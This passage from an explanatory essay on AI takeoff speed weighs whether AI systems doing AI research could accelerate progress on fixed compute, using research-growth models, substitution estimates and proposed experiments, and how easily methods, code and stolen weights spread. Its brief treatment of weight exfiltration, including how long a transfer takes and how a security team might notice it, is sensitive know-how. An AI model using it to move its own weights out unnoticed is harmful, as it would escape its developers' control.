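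The third step leaves out where the jump starts and how much computing power the new method needs. Taking a machine from the level of a mouse to that of a monkey would be a large jump but not a takeoff. One reply to Rice added that a short algorithm might run so slowly that the fastest supercomputers could barely manage it, and might slow down further as it learned. Its progress would then depend on the supply of chips. Training takes time even on a big enough cluster, and Chan and colleagues note that large runs can last three months or more. Developers can shorten the wait by improving an existing model instead of training a new one, although nobody knows how much improvement is possible that way.

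A short core is therefore compatible with either a sudden or a gradual takeoff. It makes a sudden takeoff somewhat easier to imagine, since one team could understand the whole program. But whether one happens depends on how the gains arrive and how much compute they need, and a forecaster can't infer either from the program's length.

### From large content to gradual progress

Robin Hanson expected gradual progress because a mind's content is large and accumulates piece by piece. He is right that the content is large, but people have already written much of it down, and a machine can absorb that part far faster than they produced it. Cotra estimates that a person would need about 100 lifetimes to read GPT-3's 300 billion training tokens. The same reply to Rice describes a hypothetical AI that absorbs 50 million books and 100,000 years of video in a day. If a machine could do that, the amount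 of content would make its takeoff *more* abrupt, because so much would already be available to absorb.

Hanson's inference works better for knowledge that nobody has recorded yet. Chan and colleagues expect the supply of internet text to grow too slowly to support even the current pace of progress after 2028. In mathematics and programming, models can generate their own attempts and learn from the ones that succeed. In biology, an experiment may take weeks, and having an AI run it doesn't make the cells grow faster. A forecaster should therefore expect faster progress where feedback is quick and easy to get, whatever the size of the content.

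### Whether research can speed itself up without more chips

The most important dispute about suddenness is whether AI systems that do AI research could keep accelerating progress if the number of chips stayed the same. These systems could find better algorithms, which would make the next systems better researchers, and so on. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI reached expert level at today's running costs, one leading developer's current chips could run the equivalent of millions of top researchers.

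A standard model of research makes the question precise. Let $A$ be the efficiency of the algorithms and $F$ the research effort. Then

$$\text{growth rate of } A \;\propto\; A^{-\beta} F^{\lambda}$$

where $\beta$ measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, and $\lambda$ measures how much extra effort helps. Suppose AI does all the research. On a fixed set of chips, doubling efficiency doubles the number of AI researchers, so $F$ grows in proportion to $A$, and the growth rate is proportional to $A^{\lambda - \beta}$. Progress accelerates if $\lambda$ is greater than $\beta$, or in other words if $r = \lambda/\beta$ is greater than 1.

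*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) gives central estimates of $r$ between 1.2 and 1.9 for three fields of AI research, as Chan and colleagues report. If $r$ stayed in that range and nothing else slowed progress, the pace of progress would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

Researchers need compute to test their ideas, and a fixed number of chips can run only so many tests. Ho and Whitfill also estimated from a laboratory's inputs that compute accounts for about two-thirds of research effort and labour for one-third. On that estimate, a thousandfold increase in AI researchers raises effort only tenfold if compute is fixed. This divides the effective value of $r$ by three, so even an $r$ of 1.9 becomes 0.63, and progress fades instead of accelerating.

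That calculation still lets labour partly replace compute. If compute is harder to replace, there is an absolute limit to how much extra labour can achieve. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes an argument by Epoch AI from American manufacturing, where one estimate puts the elasticity of substitution between workers and equipment at 0.7, which means each is hard to replace with the other. If AI research were similar, and labour and compute started out equally important, an unlimited number of AI researchers could raise total effort only about fivefold. But the estimate is a weak guide to such an extreme case, because no factory has multiplied its workforce a thousandfold while keeping the same machines.

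One argument that better research can replace compute is that a good researcher gets more from each experiment by choosing it well, running a small version first and diagnosing what went wrong. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, looked for evidence in how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek divided their resources between staff and compute from 2014 to 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and the companies spent a growing share of their money on it, as expected if one input can replace the other. The estimated elasticity of substitution was 2.58.

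The same data can support the opposite conclusion. If researchers have to run experiments nearly as large as the biggest models, the relevant price is the cost of one such experiment, which rose faster than wages. The companies spent a growing share on experiments even as each became more expensive, which suggests that they couldn't do without them. On this assumption, the estimated elasticity was about zero.

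Whitfill and Wu don't claim to know which version is right. They had only 27 yearly observations, and they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training. The outcome in their model depends on how far researchers can extrapolate from small experiments. Better algorithms alone don't let a laboratory run more frontier-sized experiments, since those experiments grow along with the frontier. But if a test at a thousandth of full size is reliable, the laboratory can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one full-size test. A constant factor of a thousand doesn't change whether progress accelerates in the long run, but if AI researchers kept getting better at extrapolating, the effect would be like a growing supply of chips. Some innovations, such as the transformer, show their advantage only at large scale, which is a reason to doubt that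 AI researchers could keep getting better at this indefinitely.

Besides training and experiments, chips can be used to run AI researchers. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the compute for this as a separate input. If a laboratory has a fixed supply of chips, running more AI researchers leaves fewer chips for experiments.

The two sides make different predictions:

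| Situation | If experiments limit progress | If better research can replace them |
|---|---|---|
| The number of chips stops growing while AI researchers improve | Progress slows | Progress continues or speeds up |
| AI research labour becomes cheaper | Experiments take a larger share of spending | AI researchers take a larger share |
| Similar teams get different compute budgets at random | The team with less falls far behind | The team with less nearly keeps up |
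| The largest models keep growing | Useful experiments grow with them | Useful experiments can stay small |

Ho and Whitfill propose experiments with randomly assigned compute budgets. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report how they divide research spending between people, experiments and running AI systems that do research. Both would be far more informative than another count of merged code.

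Faster progress today doesn't settle the dispute. METR found that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, but that could be a one-time speedup rather than a self-sustaining one. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculated that for acceleration to sustain itself, each additional point on Epoch AI's capabilities index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate that the gain per point has been about 9% since coding agents appeared. Over ten points, a 9% gain compounds to 2.4 times the productivity, and a 15% gain to 4 times. They stress that their figures are rough and that the gain has been rising, so the threshold may not be far off.

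Whitfill, Snodin and Becker's forecast depends on the same dispute. They model compute as the only input to research, which rules out this kind of acceleration. If AI researchers can replace experiments, the predicted delays could shrink or disappear.

### Copying and leaks

Code size is more useful for judging how easily a method will spread once somebody has found it. An employee who changes jobs can remember a short method, and a researcher can explain it in one conversation. For example, OpenAI had built GPT-2 on the transformer within two years of its publication. The paper contained the idea, and competent programmers could write the code themselves.

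Length matters less when someone copies code. At 40 bytes a line, nanoGPT's 600 lines take up 24 kilobytes, and Claude Code's 512,000 lines take up about 20 megabytes. Over a connection of 100 megabits a second, nanoGPT would take about two thousandths of a second to send, and Claude Code less than two seconds. The Claude Code leak showed that half a million lines can leak in a single accident. A trillion weights take up 2 terabytes and would take nearly two days to send, which gives a security team more time to notice.

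A rival that has the method still needs the data, the chips and the practical knowledge that never made it into the code to build the model. Moonshot could copy Muon's dozen lines, but when instability appeared in large models, its researchers had to solve it themselves. Even a rival that stole the weights would need hardware to run them. Barak pointed out in 2022 that the models of the time already needed dozens of chips just to store their weights, so nobody could make unlimited copies.

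This partly reverses Rice's inference about takeoff. A compact core might let one team move ahead suddenly, but it would make the lead harder to keep, because rivals with enough chips could catch up in about the time it takes to learn the idea and finish a training run. Chan and colleagues cite a May 2026 finding that open models were about four months behind the best closed ones. That gap is short compared with the years it would take to write a large code base by hand, though it doesn't show how much the followers copied and how much they worked out for themselves.
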